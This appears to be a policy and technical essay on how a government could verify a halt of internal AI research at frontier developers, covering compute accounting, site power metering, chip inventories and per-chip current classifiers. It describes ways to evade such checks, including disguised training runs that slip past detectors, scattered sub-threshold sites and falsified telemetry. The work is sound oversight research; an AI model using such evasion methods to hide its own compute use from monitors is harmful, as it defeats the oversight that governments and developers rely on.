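# Verifying a halt of internal AI research through compute accounting and hardware mechanisms

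## What a halt would stop, and what a verifier has to tell apart

A halt on internal AI research is an order to an AI company to stop using its computers to make more capable models. It would apply to frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models and sell access to them. They do both on accelerators, chips built for AI computation such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which they wire together into clusters of thousands or more. The same chips can do either job, and developers can switch them with a software command. A government that wants the research to stop while customers keep their service therefore needs a way to check which job the chips are doing. The verifier is the government body or auditor that does this checking.

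The question gained political weight in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for "pacing" automated AI development. Automated development here means AI research that AI systems increasingly carry out themselves. The think tank IFP examined the letter that August, found the word "pacing" vague and suggested a mild interpretation. Once research crossed a set risk threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move computing power and staff toward customers, new applications and safety work. A halt would be the strictest form of pacing, and enforcing either policy requires knowing what the companies' chips are being used for.

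### What a developer's clusters do

Serving customers may take only a small part of a developer's computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example split: 64% for capability research (work that makes models more capable), 19% for serving customers, 4% for safeguard classifiers (models that screen traffic for misuse), 4% for other research, and 7% idle. These figures are illustrative and are not one company's accounts.

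The large training runs that most people associate with AI development, which take months and produce the released models, account for a small share of research spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only 9.6% went to the final runs of released models. The shares for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (text that models write for other models to learn from), and models that were never released. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so the final runs' share of the actual computation is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending. Even so, a halt that covered only the large runs would leave most research spending unaffected.

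Several other kinds of job run on the same clusters. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model toward whatever scored well. Research agents are AI models that plan experiments, write the code and launch the runs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now includes a measure of how much of the company's research its own models perform. In evaluations, developers give test questions to finished or half-finished models. Safety research uses all of these methods, since a team studying deception may need to train a deceptive model, run it as an agent and then test it. Some accelerators also sit idle between jobs or after a crash.

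### Training and inference, step by step

A model is a long list of numbers, called weights. Inference means running the model with those weights fixed. Software splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through the model's layers, each of which multiplies its input by some of the weights. This computation, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

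Training starts with a forward pass too, usually on text whose continuation the developer already has. The software measures how far the prediction missed (the loss) and then works back through the layers to find, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. That is the backward pass, and the resulting list of slopes is the gradient. Then comes the weight update. In its simplest form,

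new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient),

and the cycle starts over with fresh text, many thousands of times.

A single accelerator would take too long to finish a large training run, so developers split the work among many groups of accelerators, each with its own copy of the model and different text to train on. Each group computes a different gradient, and the groups have to exchange and average these gradients before each weight update to keep the copies identical. This exchange makes training visible in the hardware. A gradient holds one number per weight, so at two bytes per number, the gradient for a model with 100 billion weights is 200 gigabytes at every step, while an answer to a customer is a few kilobytes of text.

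Data centers have the wiring for this. Their basic unit is the rack, a cabinet that now holds the equivalent of about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to the essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* Short copper links join the chips inside a rack. A fast backend network joins the racks to each other at around 400 gigabytes a second, and a slower frontend network connects them to storage, the company's other systems and the internet. The 200-gigabyte gradient crosses the backend network in half a second. It would take more than half an hour over an ordinary internet link, which the essay puts at 100 megabytes a second. Inference needs very little bandwidth by comparison. From Google's published token counts and estimated stock of chips, the essay calculates that each rack receives about 20 kilobytes of input a second.

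Many of the physical checks in the literature rely on this gap between training and inference, but reinforcement learning blurs it. Most of its computation goes into generating attempts, which is inference, and only the updates are training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that verifiers can currently tell the two apart by their computational signatures, but warns that they may lose that ability as training and inference converge. It adds that the distinction matters less once developers make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer at inference time.

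### Three kinds of halt

The bluntest way to halt research is to switch off every accelerator. This avoids having to define research, but it also cuts off service to customers. The forum writer David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably take this form, because the tools for anything finer are not ready to deploy, and that verification technology would let the data centers turn back on. IFP similarly concludes that international agreements would for now need large-scale inspections or shutdowns.

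A ban on training lets accelerators keep running but forbids using them to change model weights, either entirely or in runs above a set size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses a version of this as one test case, which is to show that known chips are not carrying out a training run above an agreed threshold. The ban would stop large training runs and the weight updates in reinforcement learning. Research agents could still write code, and teams could still generate synthetic data and design the next model, because this work either is inference or needs no accelerators. Finished ideas would accumulate until training resumed. A strict ban would also affect some people it was not aimed at, such as safety researchers who train small models and customers who pay to adapt a model to their own data.

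For that reason *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats training and research separately. It would limit training by setting thresholds in FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations, and countries would check compliance by tracking chips and their use. It would ban dangerous research by law and verify the ban with a mix of methods. Existing AI applications could continue.

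The third kind of halt is a cap or a ban on capability research itself, whatever form the computation takes. In Larsen and Dean's example, a cap cuts capability research from 64% to 19% of computing power, and customer service grows from 19% to 51%. A ban would cut the research share to zero. This kind of halt comes closest to what a government would want, but it is the hardest to define in writing.

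In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition of capability research that reasonable experts would mostly agree on, and under which restricting the listed work would slow progress even if companies relabel their projects. They point out that counting everything an AI company does as capability research would easily meet these requirements. They make an exception for narrow safety work so that a company can spend its remaining computing power on safety, and another for narrow product development because outside access spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. They would drop these exceptions if they proved too hard to judge. They don't claim that their definition matches which work ends up improving capabilities, and they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than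 let some real capability research through.

### Six distinctions, from coarse to fine

Each type of halt requires the verifier to make different distinctions. The table lists six, roughly from easiest to hardest, and a verifier who can make one may not be able to make the next.

| What the verifier tells apart | Two jobs on either side of the line | What stays mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| On or off | A running cluster and a dark one | Every kind of work |
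| AI or other computing | A language model and a weather simulation | Training and inference |
| Training or inference | A training run and a chatbot | Chatbots, evaluations and research agents |
| Permitted or other model | An approved model and its unreleased successor | Everyone who uses the approved model |
| Customers or the developer's own staff and agents | A customer's coding agent and the developer's research agent | Safety and capability research |
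| Safety or capability research | A study of deception and a trial of a faster training method | Work that serves both purposes |

Verifying a full shutdown requires only the distinction in the top row, and verifying a ban on training requires the one in the third. A cap on capability research requires the bottom two, which existing proposals address in the least detail. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, says verifiers can check, now or soon, how computing power is split between training and inference. Even if they can, this may not help much. The forum post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that such totals are weak evidence of compliance when someone is developing AI covertly.

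The engineering literature does include finer goals. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a platform meant to verify that chips are running inference rather than training, that only approved models are used, and that they are not put to any use on a forbidden list. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the hardware firm Amodo, gives the sample claim that a set of chips is running a specific model that has passed certain tests. Its example of where such a model might run is internal AI research, so a developer could fully satisfy that check while using the tested model to design the next one.

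Research agents are the difficult case throughout. Suppose a customer asks a coding agent to speed up a training script, and an employee of the developer asks the same model to do the same thing. The forward passes are identical, so no measurement of the chip can distinguish the two requests. The verifier has to find out who sent the request and, for the last row of the table, why they sent it.

### Declared work, undeclared work

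*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful overview of the whole verification problem. The party under inspection, called the Prover, declares what it used its accelerators for, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential. The verifier must then establish that the declared work follows the rules and that there is no undeclared work. These two goals divide into four subgoals.

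- 1A: the declared work happened as declared. If the developer reports that a cluster spent the week serving a certain model to customers, the outputs really came from that model.
- 1B: the declared work is allowed. An honest log entry for a forbidden experiment passes 1A and fails here.
- 2A: the known data centers did nothing else. The declared jobs account for the accelerators' time.
- 2B: there are no hidden data centers, and no large scattered collections of chips that could do the work instead.

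If all four hold, compliance follows logically. A developer bent on cheating will pick the easiest route, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance at the weakest point. The report acknowledges that small violations at several points can also add up. Proposals for new technology usually address only part of the list. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, would record a cluster's inputs and outputs as raw evidence for 1A and 1B. It leaves others to judge compliance and does not address hidden data centers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, puts most weight on the second half of the list. He argues that a developer can evade nearly any restriction on research short of switching off the chips by doing the forbidden work on computing power that nobody effectively monitors.

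Baker and colleagues include halts among the rules their framework could serve, but they mean a halt in which a developer stops developing or widely deploying a model that poses unmanageable risks. The sign of a breach would be a new, better model with a suspect training history. A halt on research is broader, because an experiment can matter without producing a model that anyone would want to use. Their framework also covers only large-scale use, which they define as thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. They argue that smaller violations tend to be hard to distinguish from statistical noise. Many experiments would fall below that threshold, but a small percentage of a big fleet can still reach it. If a developer has 500,000 accelerators, an unexplained 1% is 5,000 accelerators, which is large-scale use by this definition if it lasts for months.

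### Missed violations and false alarms

Any check that relies on measurement or sampling can miss a violation or raise an alarm over honest work. The verifier sets the threshold, and a more sensitive setting catches more violations but also raises more false alarms.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports results for one such check, a method that looks for the rhythm of training steps in a site's power use. On simulated data, with an operator who made no attempt to hide, it caught at least 96% of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Even with those rates, about half of all alarms would be false if a verifier applied the test 1,000 times to a mostly honest developer and training was present on 10 of those occasions. The test would catch nine or ten of the 10, but it would also flag about ten of the 990 occasions without training.

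Longer observation makes disguised runs easier to detect. Against the best disguise the researchers found, the method missed the disguised runs in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day it caught at least 87% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

How the verifier responds to an alarm matters as much as the alarm rate. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating in steps, from a request for clarification to focused investigations, more intrusive checks, and finally temporary pauses of a cluster and partial penalties. Under a halt that is supposed to spare customers, the later steps can do serious harm, because a mistaken pause cuts off the service the government meant to protect.

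### A rival state or a company at home

Most of these designs come from people thinking about treaties, who assume a formidable opponent. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their report as an answer to how the United States and China would check each other, with well-resourced states trying to defeat the checks. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues go further and deliberately adopt four pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread training over many sites with little loss, better algorithms will quickly get more out of the same chips, armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover even that work in detail. The last two create what they call the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that would prove compliance might also make a state less secure.

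Much of the complexity in this field comes from that tradeoff. If the verifier is a rival, it cannot simply read the logs, and it would have no reason to trust them if it could. The UN board's brief likewise states that human audits require some access and trust, and that where those are missing, the hardware itself has to detect tampering.

A government can check a company under its own law much more easily than it can check a rival state. Where its audit law allows, it can compel the company to hand over job records, purchase orders and electricity bills, send inspectors into the building, and question staff who face penalties for lying. Leaks also matter less. A foreign rival obtaining a model's weights would be a strategic loss, but if the developer's own government obtained them, the concerns would be mainly commercial and about privacy. Those concerns are serious, though duties of confidentiality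 can partly address them. Anthropic already plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and it is hard to imagine one state granting another such access. IFP thinks domestic enforcement may be feasible today without new technology, through the threat of legal action alone, but worries that a purely domestic rule would put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones.

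Scher and Thiergart still expect many of their mechanisms to carry over to domestic regulation, and they stress that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. They leave a proper analysis of the domestic case, where the adversary is less capable, to future work. A government's legal reach also has gaps. The UN board points out that a developer can rent data center capacity in another jurisdiction. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programs depend on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A research program that runs mostly on AI agents may need very few accomplices, so there may be fewer potential witnesses than there used to be.

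## Full shutdown, checked by site power and a count of chips

A verifier can check a full shutdown with very little help from witnesses. Accelerators turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so a large operating site needs steady power and a way to remove the heat. Power use and heat output both drop when the accelerators are turned off. Confirming that the developer has no accelerators elsewhere is harder and requires an inventory of chips as well as a power meter.

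### What a site draws when running, idle and off

Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. The chip itself uses about 700 watts of that, and the server around it uses the rest. Cooling the building takes additional power.

Suppose an idle server draws a quarter of its full power, and a site with every server off still needs 1 megawatt for lights, security and pumps. The site then draws about 130 megawatts when running, 32.5 when idle and 1 when off. The idle and off figures are illustrative, but with any plausible values, a site with its servers off would draw far less power than one running normally.

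A small group of accelerators could still run unnoticed if its draw disappears into the ordinary ups and downs of the reading. Roughly,

smallest noticeable group = unexplained variation in site power ÷ extra power per running accelerator.

The table applies this to the same site, assuming unexplained variation of 10% when the site is off, 1% when it is idle and 5% when customers are using it.

| State of the site | Total draw | Unexplained variation | Accelerators that could run unnoticed |
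|---|---|---|---|
| All off | 1 MW | 0.1 MW | About 80 |
| All idle | 32.5 MW | 0.3 MW | About 330 |
| Half serving customers, half idle | 81 MW | 4 MW | About 4,200 |

With everything off, the meter could detect less than 0.1% of the site starting up. Inspectors could get further assurance by opening the circuit breakers and sealing them. Once customer work resumes, the amount of hidden research the meter could miss grows about fiftyfold. Even the table's figure is too low, because it assumes that hidden research adds to the customer work. If the developer moves accelerators from customers to research, total power may hardly change, and the meter could miss all 50,000. Finer electrical measurements, such as the current each chip draws, are meant to recover some of this lost information.

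A meter on the grid connection also misses electricity the developer generates on site. The verifier can meter the generators too, or measure the heat that the cooling system removes. In a water-cooled building, that heat equals the water's mass flow rate times its heat capacity times its rise in temperature. Removing 130 megawatts with a 10-degree rise takes about three tonnes of water a second, a flow that is hard to hide from an inspector in the pump room.

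Verifiers have less evidence when they can only observe a site from outside. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that large sites generally have distinctive thermal signatures, so a satellite could plausibly confirm that one has stopped producing heat. But most of the published work is about finding data centers, which is a different task from estimating how heavily they are being used. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found no public baseline assessment of what such images can and cannot show, and aimed to provide one through case studies of two sites. These limits matter little for a domestic halt, since inspectors can go inside.

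### Gathering the chips into monitored sites

Site checks only work on sites that the verifier knows about. The most detailed plan for getting accelerators into known sites is the agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted as a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, but it would not be a full shutdown. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would start slightly below the 2025 frontier. For comparison, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

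To enforce these limits, countries would place every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored site. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Small clusters would have to move, but their owners could still use them remotely. The cutoff of 16 follows from the training limits. On the drafters' fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, 16 H100s need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, while 10,000 of them reach 10²⁴ in a little over a day. Sixteen H100s also cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the cutoff by accident.

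Under the drafters' plan, authorities would start with the largest clusters, monitoring those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters could take two years, but the treaty text gives countries only 120 days to find and gather every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The two-year estimate seems more realistic.

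As a fallback, the agreement requires owners to power off hardware when inspectors cannot get enough assurance that it is not doing prohibited work. Inspectors must then keep verifying that it stays off. How often this would happen depends on what AI models can do. The drafters wrote that models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much through inference, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that checks on inference would become harder, and perhaps impossible, as models improved. Their assumption about model capabilities is much weaker now that developers track how much of their research their own models perform. If inspectors can't tell a research agent from a customer's chatbot, the fallback could require shutting down many of the clusters that the agreement was supposed to leave running.

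### Counting what is outside

The usual way to bound the number of undeclared accelerators is to count how many factories have made and subtract those accounted for. The count is easier because few companies control key steps in the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines.

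*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) does this subtraction with data from the research group Epoch AI. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

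A government can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch's catalog of large data centers covers sites that house only 15% of the chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes Epoch's staff assembling the catalog from satellite images, building permits and local legal documents. It was never meant to be complete, and a government could find many more of the chips. It can demand sales records from chip makers and server vendors, question the technicians who install cooling systems, and send inspectors to any suspicious building. Independent estimates can help check the totals. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database of chip locations inferred from customs and production data, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two counts for China, one based on chip purchases and the other on the needs of its models.

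Physical searches quickly become less effective as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, using Koopmanschap and Barten's rounder figure of 1 kilowatt per chip. It needs large chillers or cooling towers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square meters. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. At 100, it fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning equipment. One automated classifier of satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a tiny sample, but the misses are consistent with smaller sites having less distinctive cooling equipment.

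Electricity records have the same weakness. Data centers draw power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories, and a 100-kilowatt site is hard to pick out among millions of commercial customers. A state could also avoid the grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers hiding data centers underwater, but leaves open whether anyone could build one big enough to train a frontier model. A private company lacks a navy's options and would more likely use leased buildings or other firms' data centers.

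Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to conceal them. If someone does, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### Training on scattered hardware

Under the agreement's assumptions, 16 accelerators are harmless on their own, but a developer could create a risk by linking many groups of 16. Ordinary training needs very fast connections because it exchanges gradients at every step. A family of methods called DiLoCo lets each group train its own copy of the model for a number of steps and then send the others a compressed summary of the changes, so a household internet connection can be enough.

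Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a simulator to see how far this could go. The imagined evader keeps every site within the original limit of 16 H100-equivalents, connects them at 100 megabits a second, and has about two years. The simulator discounts the raw computation twice:

effective compute = raw operations × efficiency of distributed training × fit of model size to compute.

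The middle factor accounts for the compute the evader loses because the copies drift apart between exchanges and the summaries are imprecise. The last factor accounts for limited memory. Each site has to hold a whole copy of the model, or share one with a few other sites, so the evader ends up training a model that is too small for the compute spent on it. In the simulated run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the first of these discounts leaves 37% of the raw operations, and the second leaves about 63% of that. The table lists training compute after the first discount, and its last column shows what remains after both.

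| Training compute (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴, the agreement's limit | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵, as for Meta's Llama 3.1 | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The top rows are worrying because two rooms of hardware, each too small to need registration, could break the agreement's central limit. The bottom rows are much less certain, because Rahman fitted the simulator to experiments with at most 16 copies of models no larger than 16 billion weights. The largest real run of this type used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the agreement's limit. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP also multiplies the hardware cost by more than 100 but only triples the effective compute.

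Part of the problem was that the agreement defined a cluster by computing speed but not memory, so an evader could choose older chips with plenty of memory. Fifty of Nvidia's A100s are about as fast as 16 H100s but have more than three times the memory. MIRI has since extended the definition to cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This makes cheating more expensive but doesn't prevent it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) says that the change nearly doubles the evader's costs and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's paper, a month later, gives the same fivefold increase in sites but puts the extra cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run at roughly 50%.

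The number of people involved might prevent such a violation. MIRI argues that an illicit network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that somebody would talk. But the biggest network in Rahman's results has fewer than 5,000 sites, and the cheaper violations need a few dozen at most, which a small, loyal team could maintain. Rahman rates whistleblower programs highly against private groups but poorly against states. A chip registry backed by location reports from the chips is rated high against private groups and medium against states, while monitoring internet traffic is rated poorly against both.

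Those results are for pretraining, the long first stage of training, which Rahman chose because it is the hardest to scatter. A halt on research has a more basic weakness, because testing a faster training method on a small model may take only one group of 16 accelerators and no network. Twenty such groups could run 20 separate experiments, and finding one would reveal nothing about the others.

### From 0.1% to 5%

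Estimates of how much computing power would escape monitoring differ by a factor of 50. The lowest, 0.1% of the world's total, comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presents the scenario as a road map for governments, not a prediction. The group's supplement on covert projects estimates that governments could track down all but 1.5% of existing chips, because sellers keep customer records and most chips sit in large sites.

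The share can then fall even if nobody finds another hidden chip. If new accelerators all go to monitored sites and the world's stock grows fifteenfold, 1.5% becomes 0.1%. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million. All of these figures depend on governments cooperating closely and on tracking new chips almost perfectly from the factory onward.

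The 5% figure comes from Koopmanschap and Barten's subtraction, since a million chips is about 5% of 20.2 million. They offer it as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Many of those chips probably belong to ordinary small companies that no researcher has looked into. But a chip with a known owner can still be in an unknown place, so a hidden cluster could exceed this bound. The agreement's drafters think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, which suggests that hundreds of thousands of chips can be smuggled when controls are loose. For the first months of a halt, 1% to 5% seems a safer planning assumption than 0.1%, which applies to a system that has already worked for years.

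Even the low figure, 0.1% of 20.2 million chips, is about 20,000 chips. If each matched an H100 and they all worked in one cluster, they would pass the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in two months. The drafters likewise say that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

None of these percentages applies directly to a halt at a single company. Most of the world's unaccounted chips have nothing to do with OpenAI or Anthropic, and a government can compare a company's declared fleet with its suppliers' invoices. A larger gap is that the halted developer could rent computing power. A cloud provider's accelerators may be fully accounted for in a national inventory and still run the developer's experiments. The order would therefore have to cover rentals, and the verifier would need the providers' customer records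 as well as the developer's own. A shutdown that covered every company would remove this option.

### The price of certainty

Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown of known sites as the check that remains reliable when all others leave doubt. Once the chips are in one facility, an operator can cut their power from a single point. The verifier doesn't need to read code or inspect models, so the developer's secrets stay safe. The method also works on every chip already installed.

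A full shutdown also stops everything else the chips do. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative split, 27% of computing power goes to customer service, misuse screening and other research that would stop along with capability research. People with no interest in AI research would immediately press for the machines to be turned back on. Koopmanschap and Barten make a related argument for finer checks, which they expect to raise political support for an agreement by letting permitted work continue.

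Switching the chips back on is also easy. This is convenient for customers, but it makes the halt easier to break, so inspectors have to keep watching for as long as the order lasts. Destroying the chips and closing the factories would give more lasting assurance, since a country that broke the rules might then need a decade or more to rebuild. The agreement's drafters considered this but chose to keep the chips, judging that with good tracking the extra safety was not clearly worth the loss.

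A government could also shut down part of a fleet. If the developer in that example kept only enough accelerators running for customers and misuse screening, 23% of its computing power would stay on, and the verifier could use site power meters to confirm that the rest was off. The verifier still couldn't tell what the running accelerators were doing. But even if the developer stopped serving customers and used every running accelerator for research, that research would take up at most 23% of the original fleet's computing power, down from 64%.

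## Measuring the current drawn by each chip

Once a government lets some accelerators keep running, the site's total power shows little about what each one is doing. A verifier can learn much more by measuring each accelerator separately, many times a second. Recent experiments did this with a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that clips around a chip's supply cable and picks up the magnetic field of the current inside. The coil works without electrical contact or the operator's software, so the verifier can own it, seal it in place and read it directly. It responds only to changes in the current, so it records how the current fluctuates as the chip works but not the average consumption.

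### Why training and inference draw current differently

A chip draws more current when more of its transistors switch on and off. They switch most when the chip does arithmetic at full speed, and less when it waits for data from memory. Training and inference involve different mixes of arithmetic and waiting.

Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. *From Servers to Sites* (2026), a study of the power needs of inference clusters, reports that the chip draws 80–90% of its rated power in this stage. In the second stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. The chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory at every step, so the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting, and the draw falls to 40–60%. A busy server handles many requests at once, some in prefill and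 others in decode, so its current rises and falls with the traffic.

Training draws current in a more regular pattern. The forward and backward passes involve heavy arithmetic. The weight update that follows involves little arithmetic but reads and rewrites a very large number of weights, so memory speed limits it and the current dips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this quieter phase is what most helps distinguish training. When a training job saves a checkpoint, or copy of its model, computation also largely pauses and power drops to a plateau, while steady serving produces no such large periodic drops, according to *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset of GPU power recordings.

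When thousands of chips train together, they pause at the same time to exchange gradients, which makes their combined power draw swing. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports that in H100 clusters these swings repeat at intervals ranging from one second to tens of seconds. A site meter can detect them. A chip training on its own doesn't have these pauses, and Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed a single A100's draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts.

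A chip's average behavior is also a poor guide to whether it is training a model. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried 286 non-training setups on one type of H100, and 101 of them had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range of training. Detectors therefore have to use how the signal changes over time.

### Detectors that learn from examples of training

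Researchers usually build a classifier. They record and label many examples of training, inference and other computing, then use a program to find the features that separate the groups.

Gargiulo and Kulp built a classifier from 930 five-second recordings of a single Nvidia H200, covering 17 models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. It sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were absent from its examples. All of its inference examples were prefill, though, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would recognize decode, the stage in which a chatbot produces its answers.

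The researchers then recorded training under four disguises and tested a detector on each after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises but only 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the dip of a weight update raised the last figure to at least 98%. The disguises also cut training speed by 28–69% on the four models for which the paper gives figures.

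Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second, without an external probe. On nine types of GPU, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to catch them. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier's inner workings, and some disguised runs escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After retraining on other disguises, the classifier detected 43–87% of the hardest ones it hadn't seen. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised jobs that used several chips (up to eight), helped by the traffic between the chips.

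These counters are free to read, but the readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could invent readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on tamper-resistant counters and signed readings, which are not yet available. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explores measuring timing and memory behavior instead, for cases where the verifier can trust neither the chip nor the computer around it. A clamped probe avoids false readings, but the verifier has to fit and protect one on every chip.

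### A detector that learns only the declared work

Scher and Thiergart doubted that these classifiers would work against a state. They guessed that a disguise might slow training by only about 20%, somewhat less than Gargiulo and Kulp later measured. They proposed a signature check as an alternative. An inspector gets temporary access to the code, confirms that the chips are running an approved job and records its electrical pattern. After that, the inspector checks only that the pattern still matches, without needing the code. The verifier doesn't have to anticipate every disguise, because any work that differs from the declaration should produce a different pattern.

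Kimpson (2026) found no earlier test of this idea with external sensors and ran one, reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. A clamped probe on a single H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current data at about 200,000 readings a second. All the AI jobs ran a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling, and the undeclared work was ordinary training, training disguised in five ways, and non-AI computing.

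The check works in four steps:

1. Software cuts the recording into five-second windows and describes each one with 25 numbers. These capture the shape of the signal and ignore its overall size.
2. A program called an isolation forest learns from windows of declared work. It splits them at random values, over and over, until each window stands alone. A typical window takes many splits to separate from its neighbors and an odd one takes few, so the number of splits gives a score for oddness.
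3. Separate recordings of declared work set the threshold, at the score that 5% of their windows exceed.
4. During monitoring, a new window starts every second. An alarm begins when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold, and it ends after five in a row stay below.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of training windows under every disguise. Kimpson then ran it continuously on recordings from a separate day, which contained 188 usable episodes of training hidden within declared inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The check caught all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, although an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. This continuous test covered only one of the five disguises.

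The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on the same day. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, and the false alarm occurred while it was idle. The chip spent less than half an hour on decode and did no prefill. With so little data, the actual rate of false alarms during decode could be as high as 6.3 an hour (the upper 95% limit).

A classifier that had learned from examples of training on the same chip did almost as well. It also caught all 188 episodes but raised three false alarms during the half hour of decode. Kimpson rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's detectors from their published recordings, and these did much worse on the new recordings. The detector that had learned from disguised training runs labeled every window of declared prefill as training. The other made that mistake in only 2.4% of windows but missed one disguised run completely. Differences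 in the measuring equipment may explain part of this, but the results still support Scher and Thiergart's case for recording the chips that the verifier will monitor.

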